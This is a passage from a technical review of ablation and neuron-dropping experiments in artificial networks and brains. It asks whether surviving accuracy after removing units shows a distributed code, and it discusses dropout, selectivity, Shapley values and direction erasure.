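Removing the unit while holding later components at the outputs they had in the intact model, with the normalization factor also fixed, shows how much of the final output would survive if the later network did not respond to the removal. If accuracy collapses under that condition but not in an ordinary ablation, the next step is to remove the unit together with the components that responded most. Ranking components by their effect in the intact model could miss these responders.

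It is unclear how large the correction should be for a single neuron. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads, as did Gong and colleagues, so the neurons in their results are mainly components that respond to an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues did intervene on single neurons, but they shifted the activity of only one or two exceptionally influential ones, on one task. In three of their model families, the counteracting components they tracked restored 6% to 11% of the lost margin in the instruction-tuned models and 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. Both ranges are far below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found for whole attention layers.

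## Training experiments: networks made to spread or concentrate information

Ablating a unit in a trained network tests only the solution that training happened to produce. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the rest of the network learned to work with that unit present. A drop in performance after its removal therefore doesn't prove that a network trained without such units would do worse. A small drop doesn't prove that the unit's properties are unimportant either, since other units may share them.

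In a training experiment, researchers change how networks learn so that some rely on more units than others, then compare them on the same task. If the networks that spread their information more also tolerate more damage, and differ in no other way, the spread is probably the cause. But it is hard to change only the spread, because most changes to training affect several properties at once.

### True labels and random labels

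Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the labels in three image collections, so that a network could fit the shuffled labels only by memorizing individual images. They then zeroed increasingly large random sets of units and measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict shuffled labels for new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels.

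Similarly, among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images tolerated deletions better than the five that did worst. But their learning rates also differed, which could have affected both their performance on new images and their tolerance of deletions.

The proposed explanation is that memorizing takes more capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit a unit that matters. If so, the fragile networks use more of their units than the robust ones do. Using many units protects a network only if it could work with fewer, as reliability theory also implies.

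### Dropout and copying

Dropout switches off random units during training. Morcos and colleagues argued that a network could learn to tolerate this merely by copying information across units. Suppose that three units hold the same value and the readout needs any one of them. If units fail independently, all three are lost 0.8% of the time when each has a 20% chance of failing, 12.5% of the time when the chance is 50%, and 51% of the time when it is 80%. Three copies would be nearly enough for training with 20% dropout, so training at that rate would put little pressure on the network to make a fourth.

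One experiment used digit classifiers trained with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally tolerant at all three dropout fractions, so much of their tolerance to larger deletions probably came from something other than dropout.

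These curves are consistent with copying but don't show it directly. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) trained small networks to imitate a function that a single neuron could compute from ten inputs, then compared the neurons' incoming weights. With dropout, the weights of all the neurons pointed in only two directions, which did not happen without it. Neurons whose weights point in the same direction respond to the same combination of inputs, so they are nearly copies. A one-neuron target favors this outcome, but an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 also tended to have fewer distinct directions with dropout.

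Dropout can also change which units a readout relies on. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) studied models that take as input GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Two of these numbers were closely associated with how common the word is. Models trained on the vectors relied heavily on both, and drew on most of the other numbers only when the researchers removed both. With dropout, the models relied on the numbers much more evenly, although the two still stood out when the task was to predict word frequency.

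Sajjad and colleagues describe this result as dropout making the information in a GloVe model more redundant, but the original account concerns models trained *on* GloVe vectors. Those models could get enough information from the vectors' other numbers when the two were missing. Dropout may therefore have changed which numbers the models used more than it changed where the vectors held information about frequency.

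Evidence from language models is less direct. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compared versions of Pythia-160M trained with and without dropout. In the version with dropout, about ten directions in the residual stream had much less influence on the logits. The study suggests that dropout encourages redundant encoding, but its comparison doesn't test whether any feature has a backup.

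### Batch normalization and selectivity

Batch normalization had a clearer effect on tolerance. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and the networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more tolerant of random deletions. Their units were also less class-selective, which might explain the tolerance, but batch normalization affects training in other ways too.

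Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly, by adding a term to the loss that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *y*_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives class *c*. In the second term, μ_SI is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. The second term excludes the output layer because its units have to be selective.

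The table shows results for ResNet18, a convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each setting was repeated with 20 seeds.

| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | Not reliably different from α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| +5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Every value tested from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy, while even the smallest positive value reduced it. Lower selectivity did not improve accuracy in two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10, but the losses were small. Reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered ResNet20's accuracy by about 2 points, and reducing it to a tenth lowered VGG16's by about 1 point.

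A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of units. To check for this, the researchers searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. In most layers, that maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so these layers had become less selective overall. It barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalty may have spread class selectivity over several units instead of reducing it.

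The experiment shows that these networks didn't need highly class-selective units to classify well, but not that their units carried less information, since a unit with a low selectivity index can still be informative. Selectivity also doesn't always reduce accuracy. The digit networks that Bertram and colleagues trained to specialize were as accurate as ordinary ones on unblurred images. These accuracies were measured in intact networks, so they don't show whether lower selectivity makes a network more fault tolerant.

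### One algorithm with two degrees of spread

Sager and colleagues controlled how their networks were trained and also ran deletion tests on them. The networks learned addition modulo 31, which works like a clock with 31 hours, so that 20 + 15 = 4. They trained on 60% of the 961 possible pairs of numbers. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It first memorized the training pairs and only much later began to get the others right, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. By then it represented each number as an angle at several frequencies and added the angles.

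With ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer end up nearly unused. The training method, an optimizer called Adam, includes *weight decay*, which pulls every weight toward zero. A neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is strong enough relative to this pull. The researchers call the strength of the signal the neuron's *credit*, and they made it more equal across neurons. If *g*ⱼ is the gradient for neuron *j*'s incoming weights and *ḡ* is the average gradient size in the layer, the new gradient is

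$$\tilde g_j=\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}\Big((1-\beta)\,\|g_j\|+\beta\,\bar g\Big)$$

At β = 0, training is unchanged. At β = 1, every neuron's gradient has the same size but keeps its direction.

To measure the spread, they used the size *a*ⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed an *effective number* of neurons:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The effective number of neurons is 4 when four neurons have equal sizes, and 1.6 when their sizes are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Equalizing credit raised this number from about 154 to 254. Training loss stayed within a few percent, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both networks used the same algorithm, according to tests of their frequencies and outputs.

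Outgoing weights alone could be misleading, because a neuron with small weights may be very active. Applying the same formula to the effect of removing each neuron also gave a higher value for the equalized network, 80% of the layer compared with 42%.

The researchers then deleted neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining. In the table, a neuron's size again means the size of its outgoing weights. The areas are calculated over deletions of up to 80% of the layer and would equal 1 if accuracy stayed at 100%.

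| Order of deletion | Measure | Concentrated (β = 0) | Distributed (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Area under accuracy curve | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest first | Area under accuracy curve | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging first (greedy) | Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest first | Share removed with accuracy still at least 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Least damaging first (greedy) | Neurons removed with accuracy still at least 90% | 191 | 160 |

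The distributed network does better in the first three tests and worse in the last two. Even the concentrated network does not depend on a single neuron. Greedy deletion lowers its accuracy by about 2 points per neuron on average, compared with 0.8 for the distributed network. The first deletion may differ from the average, but an experiment that removed only the best unit could easily show a small loss in both networks and fail to reveal the difference between them.

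### Why the order of deletion reverses the result

A simple example shows why the reversal happens. Suppose ten units add their contributions, and the network answers correctly if the total is at least 4. In the concentrated version, five units contribute 2 each and the other five contribute nothing. In the distributed version, all ten contribute 1. Both totals start at 10. The table shows the total after five units are removed.

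| Order of deletion | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 0 | 5 |
| Random | 5 on average, but below 4 in 10% of draws | 5 |
| Smallest first | 10 | 5 |

The order of deletion does not affect the distributed version, because all its units are equal. In the concentrated version, deleting the smallest units first removes only units that contribute nothing, while deleting the largest first removes all the units that contribute to the total. Random deletion leaves both versions with the same average total, but the concentrated version's total varies from draw to draw and sometimes falls too low.

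The nearly unused neurons explain only part of the real result. They make up 33% of the layer, but the concentrated network could lose 62%, so many of the other neurons must also have been dispensable. The distributed network also had the disadvantage of starting closer to the 90% threshold, but the reversal persisted in layers of 2,048 neurons, where both networks started at 99.8%. When Sager and colleagues deleted the smallest neurons first, the concentrated network needed 143 neurons on average to stay at 95% accuracy, and the distributed one needed 1,692.

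When they instead removed the least damaging neuron at each step, the distributed network needed only about 171 neurons, so nearly equal weights don't mean that every neuron is necessary.

### Is the spread itself the cause?

Credit equalization might have improved tolerance by some means other than spreading the weights. To test this, Sager and colleagues left the gradients unchanged and forced the outgoing weights to be nearly equal in size. The resulting networks scored 0.777 under random deletion, the same as equalized networks in that experiment, and lost a similar number of neurons under greedy deletion (69 and 67). Dropout also spread the weights, to an effective number equal to 95% of the layer at 10% dropout and 99% at 50%. Those networks scored 0.79 and 0.82, slightly better than equalized networks, which had never lost a neuron in training.

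The relationship is looser for intermediate degrees of spread. One method of assigning credit raised the effective number from 61% of the layer to 73% but left tolerance to random deletion about the same (0.66 instead of 0.67). Test accuracy was also nearly 2 points lower, which would somewhat reduce the area under the curve.

The distributed network's neurons were also more specialized. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for 88% of the variation in its incoming weights, compared with 67% in the concentrated network. Each neuron helps to compute many different sums, so the code for the sum is distributed in Hinton's sense. For any one frequency, though, the layer may be closer to a local code with many spare units, although neurons tuned to the same frequency need not be exact copies. A computation can therefore be spread over more units without making each unit less selective,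 and this experiment links fault tolerance to the spreading.

The distributed network learned a new task more slowly than the concentrated one. The concentrated network learned subtraction in 640 passes through the training data, compared with 1,540 for the distributed network and 1,410 for a new network. Removing the concentrated network's nearly unused neurons beforehand eliminated about two thirds of its advantage, so those neurons evidently served as spare capacity.

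It is unclear how often larger networks reach the concentrated solution. With AdamW, a widely used optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the effective number was 91% of the layer even without equalization. In a language model with 30 million parameters, AdamW left 0.9% of the feed-forward neurons nearly unused, while the kind of weight decay used in the main experiments left 24% nearly unused. The deletion tests used modular addition, where a few frequencies are enough to solve the whole task, so they may not predict what happens to one feature among thousands in a language model.

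### Wider layers

Researchers can also give a network more units over which to spread the same task. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter to four times the standard width. They counted two kinds of unit that a network could do without: *prunable* units, which can be removed without much change to the network's output, and *redundant* units, whose activity can be reproduced by a weighted sum of other units in the layer.

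A unit can be either one without being the other. The constructions below simplify theirs to two units, and each outputs *u* when intact. The values *u* and *v* are unrelated.

| Activity of the two units | Output weights | Output without the second unit | Kind of second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, *u* | 1, 0 | *u* | Prunable and redundant |
| *u*, *v* | 1, 0 | *u* | Prunable only |
| *u*, *u* | 5.5, −4.5 | 5.5*u* | Redundant only |

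In the second row, removing the unit loses all information about *v*, but the output doesn't change because the network never used it, so a test of the output would find no loss. In the third row, the output becomes 5.5 times too large, but a retrained probe would find no loss because the remaining unit holds everything that the missing one did.

Doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units in all but two of the comparisons. Wider networks therefore tend to have a larger share of units they can do without, which helps explain why removing one has so little effect. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly, so not all of the added units were spare.

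The counts of prunable and redundant units are hard to compare in convolutional networks. Casper and colleagues treated each position in a channel's map as a separate unit when they measured prunability, removing positions at random, but treated the whole channel as one unit when they measured redundancy. Deleting scattered positions probably does less damage than deleting a channel, because neighboring positions often have similar activity. Prunable units were also not necessarily harmless to remove, since the test allowed up to 20% of the network's answers to change.

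In one image classifier, changing the random starting weights produced more prunable units and fewer redundant ones, or the reverse, while accuracy held up as width increased. Dropout, weight decay and altered training images had only modest effects on how the numbers of these units grew with width. Redundant units also became more numerous in wider networks trained on random labels, so a network can develop them without learning anything that applies to new images.

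## Recordings from brains

In an artificial network, a researcher can silence any unit and measure all the others. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing one chosen neuron in a living brain is technically difficult. Neuroscientists therefore often use *neuron-dropping analysis*. They record many neurons while an animal repeats a task, train a *decoder* (their usual name for a probe) to predict a feature from the recorded activity, and rank the neurons. They then leave the top-ranked neurons out of the data and decode again.

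The analysis removes neurons only from the data. They were firing normally during the recording, so the activity of the remaining neurons still includes any effect the removed ones had on them. Donnelly and Roegiest's test of the sentiment neuron had the same limitation. The recordings are also incomplete, because electrodes and microscopes pick up only some of the neurons in an area.

### Grips in premotor cortex

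*Mirror neurons* are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. In *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) recorded these neurons in the premotor cortex of two macaques. The monkeys grasped four objects, each requiring a different grip, or watched an experimenter do so. The researchers decoded the grip from the activity of 240 mirror neurons. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

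They retrained the decoder for every selection of neurons, but retraining makes no difference for a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates each neuron's firing rates separately and adds up the evidence as if the neurons were independent. Leaving out a neuron only removes its term from the sum.

In one test, the researchers ranked the neurons by grip selectivity at each moment and divided them into thirds. The 80 most selective neurons did about as well as all 240, and the middle 80 also decoded the grip well above chance. The 80 least selective did no better than chance between the object's appearance and the monkey's own movement, but they did better than chance during the movement and while the hand held the object.

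In a second test, they excluded the 120 neurons that were most selective at one moment and measured accuracy throughout the action. For comparison, they excluded 120 random neurons, 500 times. Excluding the selective neurons reduced accuracy significantly more only at or near the moment used for the ranking. Different neurons carry information about the grip at different times, so no single ranking identifies the most informative neuron for the whole action. The drop at the ranking moment may be somewhat exaggerated, because the ranking apparently used some of the same trials as the test.

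Chatzimichail and colleagues recorded the neurons in separate sessions and combined the recordings as if the neurons had been active together. This discards any correlated noise, which would affect both the accuracy and the loss. Because each object always went with the same grip, the decoder may have used information about the object as well as the grip.

### Dropping neurons until accuracy reaches chance

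Kim, Panichello and Moore (2026), in *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts*, removed neurons one at a time. Three macaques had to remember which of eight locations a cue had marked and then look toward it. Probes in the prefrontal cortex recorded 8,225 units in 25 sessions, an average of 329 at once. (Some of these units may combine spikes from several neighboring neurons.)

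For each session, the researchers trained a linear decoder to predict the location from the neurons' spike counts. They ranked the neurons by the average size of their weights and removed them in order, starting with the largest. After every removal they recalculated cross-validated accuracy from the remaining neurons, which implies that they retrained the decoder each time. They called a neuron "selective" if they removed it before accuracy became indistinguishable from the 12.5% expected from guessing.

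| Period of the task | Share of neurons classed as selective |
|---|---|
| Cue | 47% |
| Memory delay | 44% |
| Eye movement | 57% |

In a session of average size, about 150 neurons therefore had to be removed before the decoder could no longer identify the location. Kim and colleagues describe the selective neurons as necessary for accuracy above chance, but the analysis shows this only for the group, not for any individual neuron.

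The shares also depend on the number of trials. With 400 trials, any accuracy up to about 16% would count as chance, so the neurons classed as non-selective could still carry a little information. The researchers also left out sessions in which accuracy never fell to chance. The location was hardest to remove in those sessions, so the typical spread may be wider than the table suggests.

The remaining neurons could still carry information even if the true score were 12.5%. Two neurons can each have the same average spike count for every location, yet fluctuate together for one location and in opposite directions for another. The extreme case is the parity code, which a linear decoder can't read at all. Kim and colleagues found location-dependent correlations about as often between non-selective neurons as between selective ones. They did not measure how much these correlations would improve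 decoding, because the number of trials needed grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons.

### Cleaned signals from motor cortex

*Revealing unexpected complex encoding but simple decoding mechanisms in motor cortex* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same neurons appeared fragile or robust depending on how the researchers processed the recordings. Three monkeys performed different reaching tasks, and the researchers decoded movement velocity from 90 to 159 neurons or recording channels per monkey. They ranked the neurons by how well a linear formula predicted each one's activity from the movement, then removed them in order, starting with the best predicted.

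With the raw recordings, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers dropped the best neurons, and velocity was decoded badly from the poorly tuned neurons left at the end. The researchers then trained a neural network to split each neuron's activity into a movement-related part and a remainder. They trained it both to reproduce the recordings and to produce signals from which velocity could be decoded. With the movement-related part alone, accuracy stayed high even after they dropped many of the best neurons.

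The table shows results for one monkey's poorly tuned neurons, for which the linear formula explained at most 3% of the activity. The scores are *R*² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction of velocity.

| Decoder | Raw activity | Movement-related part |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.044 | 0.616 |
| Nonlinear | 0.374 | 0.753 |

Li and colleagues conclude that poorly tuned neurons carry rich information and can make up for the loss of well-tuned ones. They don't state whether they retrained the decoders after each removal.

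The separation step weakens this conclusion, because the network computed every neuron's movement-related part from the activity of all the neurons, including those dropped later. Suppose a weak neuron's activity is 0.1 times the velocity plus a lot of noise, and the velocity can be computed exactly from strong neurons. The network can use the strong neurons to output 0.1 times the velocity as the weak neuron's cleaned signal. A decoder can then recover the velocity exactly by multiplying that signal by 10, even after the researchers drop the strong neurons.

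Li and colleagues rejected this objection for two reasons. First, most cleaned signals resembled their own neuron's raw activity more than any other neuron's (78 of 90 in one monkey, 153 of 159 in another and all 91 in the third). Second, the remainders contained little information about movement, and Li and colleagues expected borrowed information to leave a trace there. But the remainder in the example above is pure noise and would pass this second test. A cleaned signal can also keep its own neuron's average rate and tuning while taking the velocity at each moment from other neurons.

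Li and colleagues also report that they could not recover the rich information by cleaning the poorly tuned neurons alone, so those neurons would not be enough for this method if the well-tuned ones were really lost. The journal eLife rated the study's evidence "incomplete". The score of 0.374 is better evidence of redundancy because it comes from raw activity. It shows that the linear ranking underestimated some neurons, much as removing place-like units from vision networks left other units useful for decoding location.

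### Noise and unrecorded neurons

The decoding results from brains resemble those from artificial networks in several ways. A feature often stays readable without the highest-ranked units, weakly tuned units are useful in combination, and the size of the loss depends on the ranking and the decoder. But an artificial network usually gives the same activity for the same input, and a researcher can run it on as many inputs as necessary. A neuron's response varies from trial to trial, and an animal performs only so many trials (Chatzimichail and colleagues used nine per grip). Decoding may therefore fail because of noise or too little data, even if the neurons carry the feature.

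A loss as small as the one from removing the sentiment neuron would also be almost impossible to measure with a few dozen trials. The three studies above report the effects of dropping large groups or long sequences of neurons, and none reports the loss from removing the top-ranked neuron alone. Tampuu and colleagues did drop single neurons from their recordings of a rat's hippocampus, but they did not retrain the decoder afterward.

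In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to trigger spikes in one of up to ten chosen neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Classifiers identified the stimulated neuron from the activity of surrounding neurons about 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers dropped the most predictive 10% to 70% of the neurons, depending on the experiment. If they did not retrain the classifiers after dropping neurons, the remaining neurons could hold more information than these figures imply.

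Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that they recorded about 5% of the neurons in the neighborhood. Dropping 70% of the sample therefore leaves out only about 3.5% of the neurons that might carry the signal, and about 95% were never recorded.

A sample this small can either exaggerate or hide an area's dependence on a single neuron. Suppose that an area contains twenty copies of the sixteen-unit code, all with independent noise, and the electrodes record just one copy. Dropping the most informative recorded neuron lowers the decoder's accuracy by about 8 points, but accuracy for the whole area would stay at almost 100% without that neuron. Suppose instead that only one neuron in the area carries the feature. A random 5% sample misses it 19 times out of 20, and when it does, the analysis can't reveal that the area depends on that neuron.

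### When a neuron is really lost

When a neuron dies, it stops exciting or inhibiting its neighbors, and their activity may change immediately. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, propose that this change can preserve the information. In their theory, a tight balance of excitation and inhibition is enough to produce compensation, without any change in connections.

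For example, two neurons, A and B, might represent a signal of 60, with a later area adding up their firing rates. The signal excites both neurons, and each also receives inhibition proportional to their combined rate. Their rates stop changing when inhibition cancels excitation.

| | Rate of A | Rate of B | Combined rate | Excitation minus inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
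| A lost, B not yet responding | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A lost, B free to respond | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A lost, B unable to exceed 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Losing A halves the inhibition, so B fires faster until the combined rate is 60 again. The later area receives the same total, so it doesn't have to adapt. In the last row, B can't fire fast enough, excitation stays above inhibition, and the total remains too low. Barrett and colleagues use the term *recovery boundary* for the point beyond which excitation and inhibition are unbalanced and the network can't compensate fully.

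A neuron-dropping analysis would leave B at 30, as in the second row, because A was still working during the recording. A fixed decoder that adds the rates would give 30 instead of 60. A retrained decoder could double B's weight and get the right answer, but the change would be in the decoder, not the neuron. The analysis therefore can't test whether a circuit compensates as the theory predicts.

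The theory predicts that when an experiment silences real neurons, the surviving neurons should change their tuning. Barrett and colleagues show that compensation can explain such changes in several systems, including the primary visual cortex. This is more direct evidence than the fact that brain diseases can kill neurons for years without symptoms, since connections also have time to change in those years. Compensation does not imply a distributed code, because A and B in the example are copies.

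### A substitute in a simulated fly

Simulations let researchers remove a neuron while the rest of the circuit keeps running. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) used a model of fly walking based on a *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons. Stimulating one neuron makes the model's motor neurons oscillate in a walking rhythm. Earlier researchers had reduced the model from 4,604 neurons to 148: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and the three interneurons that connect them, numbered 277, 617 and 1167.

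Mahdavi and colleagues tested variations of this circuit on 32 new random settings of the model's parameters. They scored the rhythm from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score fell below that of the full model. They counted a run as a success if the reduced circuit scored at least 0.5.

| Interneurons in the circuit | Average loss | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 277, 617, 1167 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
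| 277, 617 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| 277, 617, 1221 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| 277, 617, 86 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| 277, 617, 1167, 86 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

Removing neuron 1167 alone destroys the rhythm. Neuron 86 restores most of it, although the average loss is still above the strict limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set. Neuron 1221 restores none of it, even though it is the same cell type as 1167, on the other side of the body. Sharing a cell type is therefore a poor guide to which neuron can act as a backup.

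Neuron 86 also improves the rhythm when 1167 is present, so it is more than a backup. Removing only neuron 86 from the four-interneuron circuit would cause a loss of less than 0.02, which could easily lead researchers to class the neuron as unimportant.

These results come from a simulation, and Mahdavi and colleagues make no claim about what a living fly needs. Even in the simulation, neuron 1167 is indispensable only in the reduced circuit. One of their automated searches ended with a larger circuit of 319 neurons that did not include 1167 and had an average loss of only 0.03, although they measured that loss during the search and not on the new settings.

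## Does surviving accuracy show a distributed code?

If a layer spreads a feature over many units, accuracy should survive the loss of the most informative one. But surviving accuracy doesn't prove that the code is distributed, because other arrangements, such as two copies of a dedicated detector, can give the same result. Suppose accuracy would survive 95% of the time with either a distributed code or two copies of a detector, but only 5% of the time with a single detector. Surviving accuracy would then favor the distributed code over the single detector by 19 to 1, but leave the odds between the distributed code and the two copies unchanged.

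The experiment is therefore good evidence against an indispensable unit, but it only weakly supports any more specific claim, including that the code is distributed. The table lists four other explanations and, for each, an experiment that would distinguish it from a distributed code.

| Rival explanation | Further experiment | Result if the rival is right | Result if the network relies on a distributed code |
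|---|---|---|---|
| Several copies of one detector | Remove the suspected copies together | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy falls slightly |
| A correlated feature that the probe uses instead | Test on inputs where the two features are unrelated | Accuracy falls to guessing | Accuracy holds up |
| An easy task, with accuracy near its ceiling | Add noise to the inputs, or measure log-loss | The loss from removing the unit grows | The loss stays small |
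| Information that is present but unused | Erase the feature from the whole layer and measure the network's own output | The output stays the same | The output gets worse |

The last alternative explanation is compatible with a distributed code, but not with the claim that the network relies on one. When accuracy is measured from the network's own output, backup components could also explain why it survives.

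### A correlated feature or an easy task

Suppose the feature is whether a photograph shows a cow. One unit tracks cows, and many others track grass. If 90% of the photographs with cows show grass and 90% of those without cows don't, a probe retrained without the cow unit can use grass to reach 90% accuracy. On a new set of photographs, where grass appears in half of those with cows and half of those without, the same probe's accuracy is 50%.

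Mutual information depends on which inputs the researcher uses, so the remaining units did carry information about cows in the original photographs. But they did so only because they responded to grass, which was correlated with cows, and a readout that relied on them would miss a cow in a barn. Testing on balanced inputs reveals this dependence, but only for correlated features that the researcher has thought of.

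An easy task hides losses in a different way. In the sixteen-unit code with doubled separations, removing the best unit lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, but adding enough noise to halve every separation raises the loss to about 8 points. In a layer of 100 units with independent noise and a separation of 0.4 each, all 100 together reach 97.7% accuracy, and removing one never lowers accuracy by more than 0.12 points, however much noise the researcher adds. Varying the difficulty therefore shows whether a code depends heavily on one unit, as long as the added noise affects all the units alike.

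### Copies, joint removal and Shapley values

Copies are harder to detect because removing one of them has no effect at any level of difficulty, so all of them have to be removed together. If the feature's only source is ten exact copies of a unit with a separation of 4, the intact layer also reaches 97.7% accuracy, but removing all ten lowers it to 50%. Removing any ten units from the evenly spread layer lowers accuracy only to 97.1%.

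Correlation within a class is a better sign that two units are candidates for joint removal than overall correlation, since any two units that track the same feature will be correlated overall. When every input is a favorable review, exact copies still fluctuate together, while units with independent noise do not.

*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take joint removals into account without requiring the researcher to guess which units belong together. They divide a network's performance among its units by averaging each unit's contribution over all possible sets of other working units. If *V*(*S*) is the score with only the units in *S* working, the value of unit *i* among *n* units is

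$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

With two perfect copies, A and B, adding A raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if B is missing and changes nothing if B is present. The average gain is 25 points, so A gets credit for half of the 50 points that the pair adds over guessing, and B gets the other half. Removing only one copy would leave accuracy at 100%, which would suggest that both are worthless.

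However, the values don't show how information about the class is distributed across the two units. The table compares the copies with a parity code and with two specialist units, each of which identifies the class for half the inputs and is silent for the rest. All figures are in points of accuracy.

| Two-unit code | Loss when one unit is removed | Loss when both are removed | Shapley value of each |
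|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Two specialists | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Parity | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Three codes with different fault tolerance get identical Shapley values. If a unit has a high Shapley value but removing it alone has no effect, it probably has a substitute, so a researcher needs to measure both the Shapley value and the effect of removing the unit alone.

The exact calculation is impossible for a real network because *n* units form 2ⁿ sets. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated the values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They put the filters in a random order, replaced each filter's output with its mean in turn, recorded how much accuracy changed at each step, and repeated this for many orders. To save time, they abandoned an order once the network performed too badly for further removals to matter,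 and concentrated on filters that might be among the top 100.

They then removed the filters with the highest values and measured accuracy on separate images.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| 20 random filters | 74% |

A network that is barely affected by losing 20 random filters can thus fail completely when it loses 20 particular ones, about 0.1% of the total. Many of the top filters were in early layers and responded to general properties such as color and texture, so the collapse shows how much the whole network depends on these filters rather than where it encodes any one feature.

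The results for single classes come closer to that. Ghorbani and Zou first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then looked among the rest for filters that mattered to one class. With the top 10 filters for "carousel" removed, the network recognized 20% of carousels, and with the top 20 removed it recognized 8%, while overall accuracy held up. When they instead ranked filters by the effect of removing each one alone, removing the top filters did less damage to the four classes shown. This suggests that some filters matter mainly when others are missing, although noise in the single-removal ranking could also contribute.

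Even Shapley values can undervalue copies in a large network. If removing filters in random order stopped the network working once a tenth of them were gone, an indispensable filter would show its effect only if it was in that first tenth, which happens 10% of the time. One of a pair of copies would show its effect only if both were in the first tenth and it was removed second, which happens 0.5% of the time. It would get about a twentieth of the indispensable filter's credit instead of half.

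### Erasing a direction

In the evenly spread layer, the feature's 100 small effects all lie along a single direction, which gives every unit the same weight. If **h** is the layer's activity and **v** is a direction of length 1, a researcher can erase the direction by subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **v** has a weight of 0.1 on each unit. Afterwards the two classes have the same average activity in every unit, and because the noise is independent and Gaussian, nothing else distinguishes them. The table compares this layer with one in which a single unit has a separation of 4 and the other 99 are idle. All accuracies are for the best possible readout.

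| What the researcher removes | Feature spread over 100 units | Feature in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| The best unit | 97.7% | 50% |
| A typical random direction | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| The feature's direction | 50% | 50% |

For the spread-out feature, removing either a unit or a random direction reduces the squared separation by about 1%. A feature can therefore be very tolerant of losing units and still depend on one dimension of the layer's activity.

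A researcher can tell an evenly spread feature from a pair of copies by the weights of the direction, which are nearly equal on all 100 units for the spread feature and large on only two for the copies. Erasing the direction doesn't by itself show that a code is distributed, since it destroys the feature in both layers. Adding a separate test that removes one unit doesn't help, because a pair of copies would also survive that removal and fail when their shared direction was erased.

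### What is left after erasure

In a trained network, researchers have to estimate the direction, and erasing one direction is often not enough. In *iterative nullspace projection*, they train a linear classifier to predict the feature, erase the direction of its weights, and train another classifier on what remains, repeating until no linear classifier predicts the feature better than guessing.

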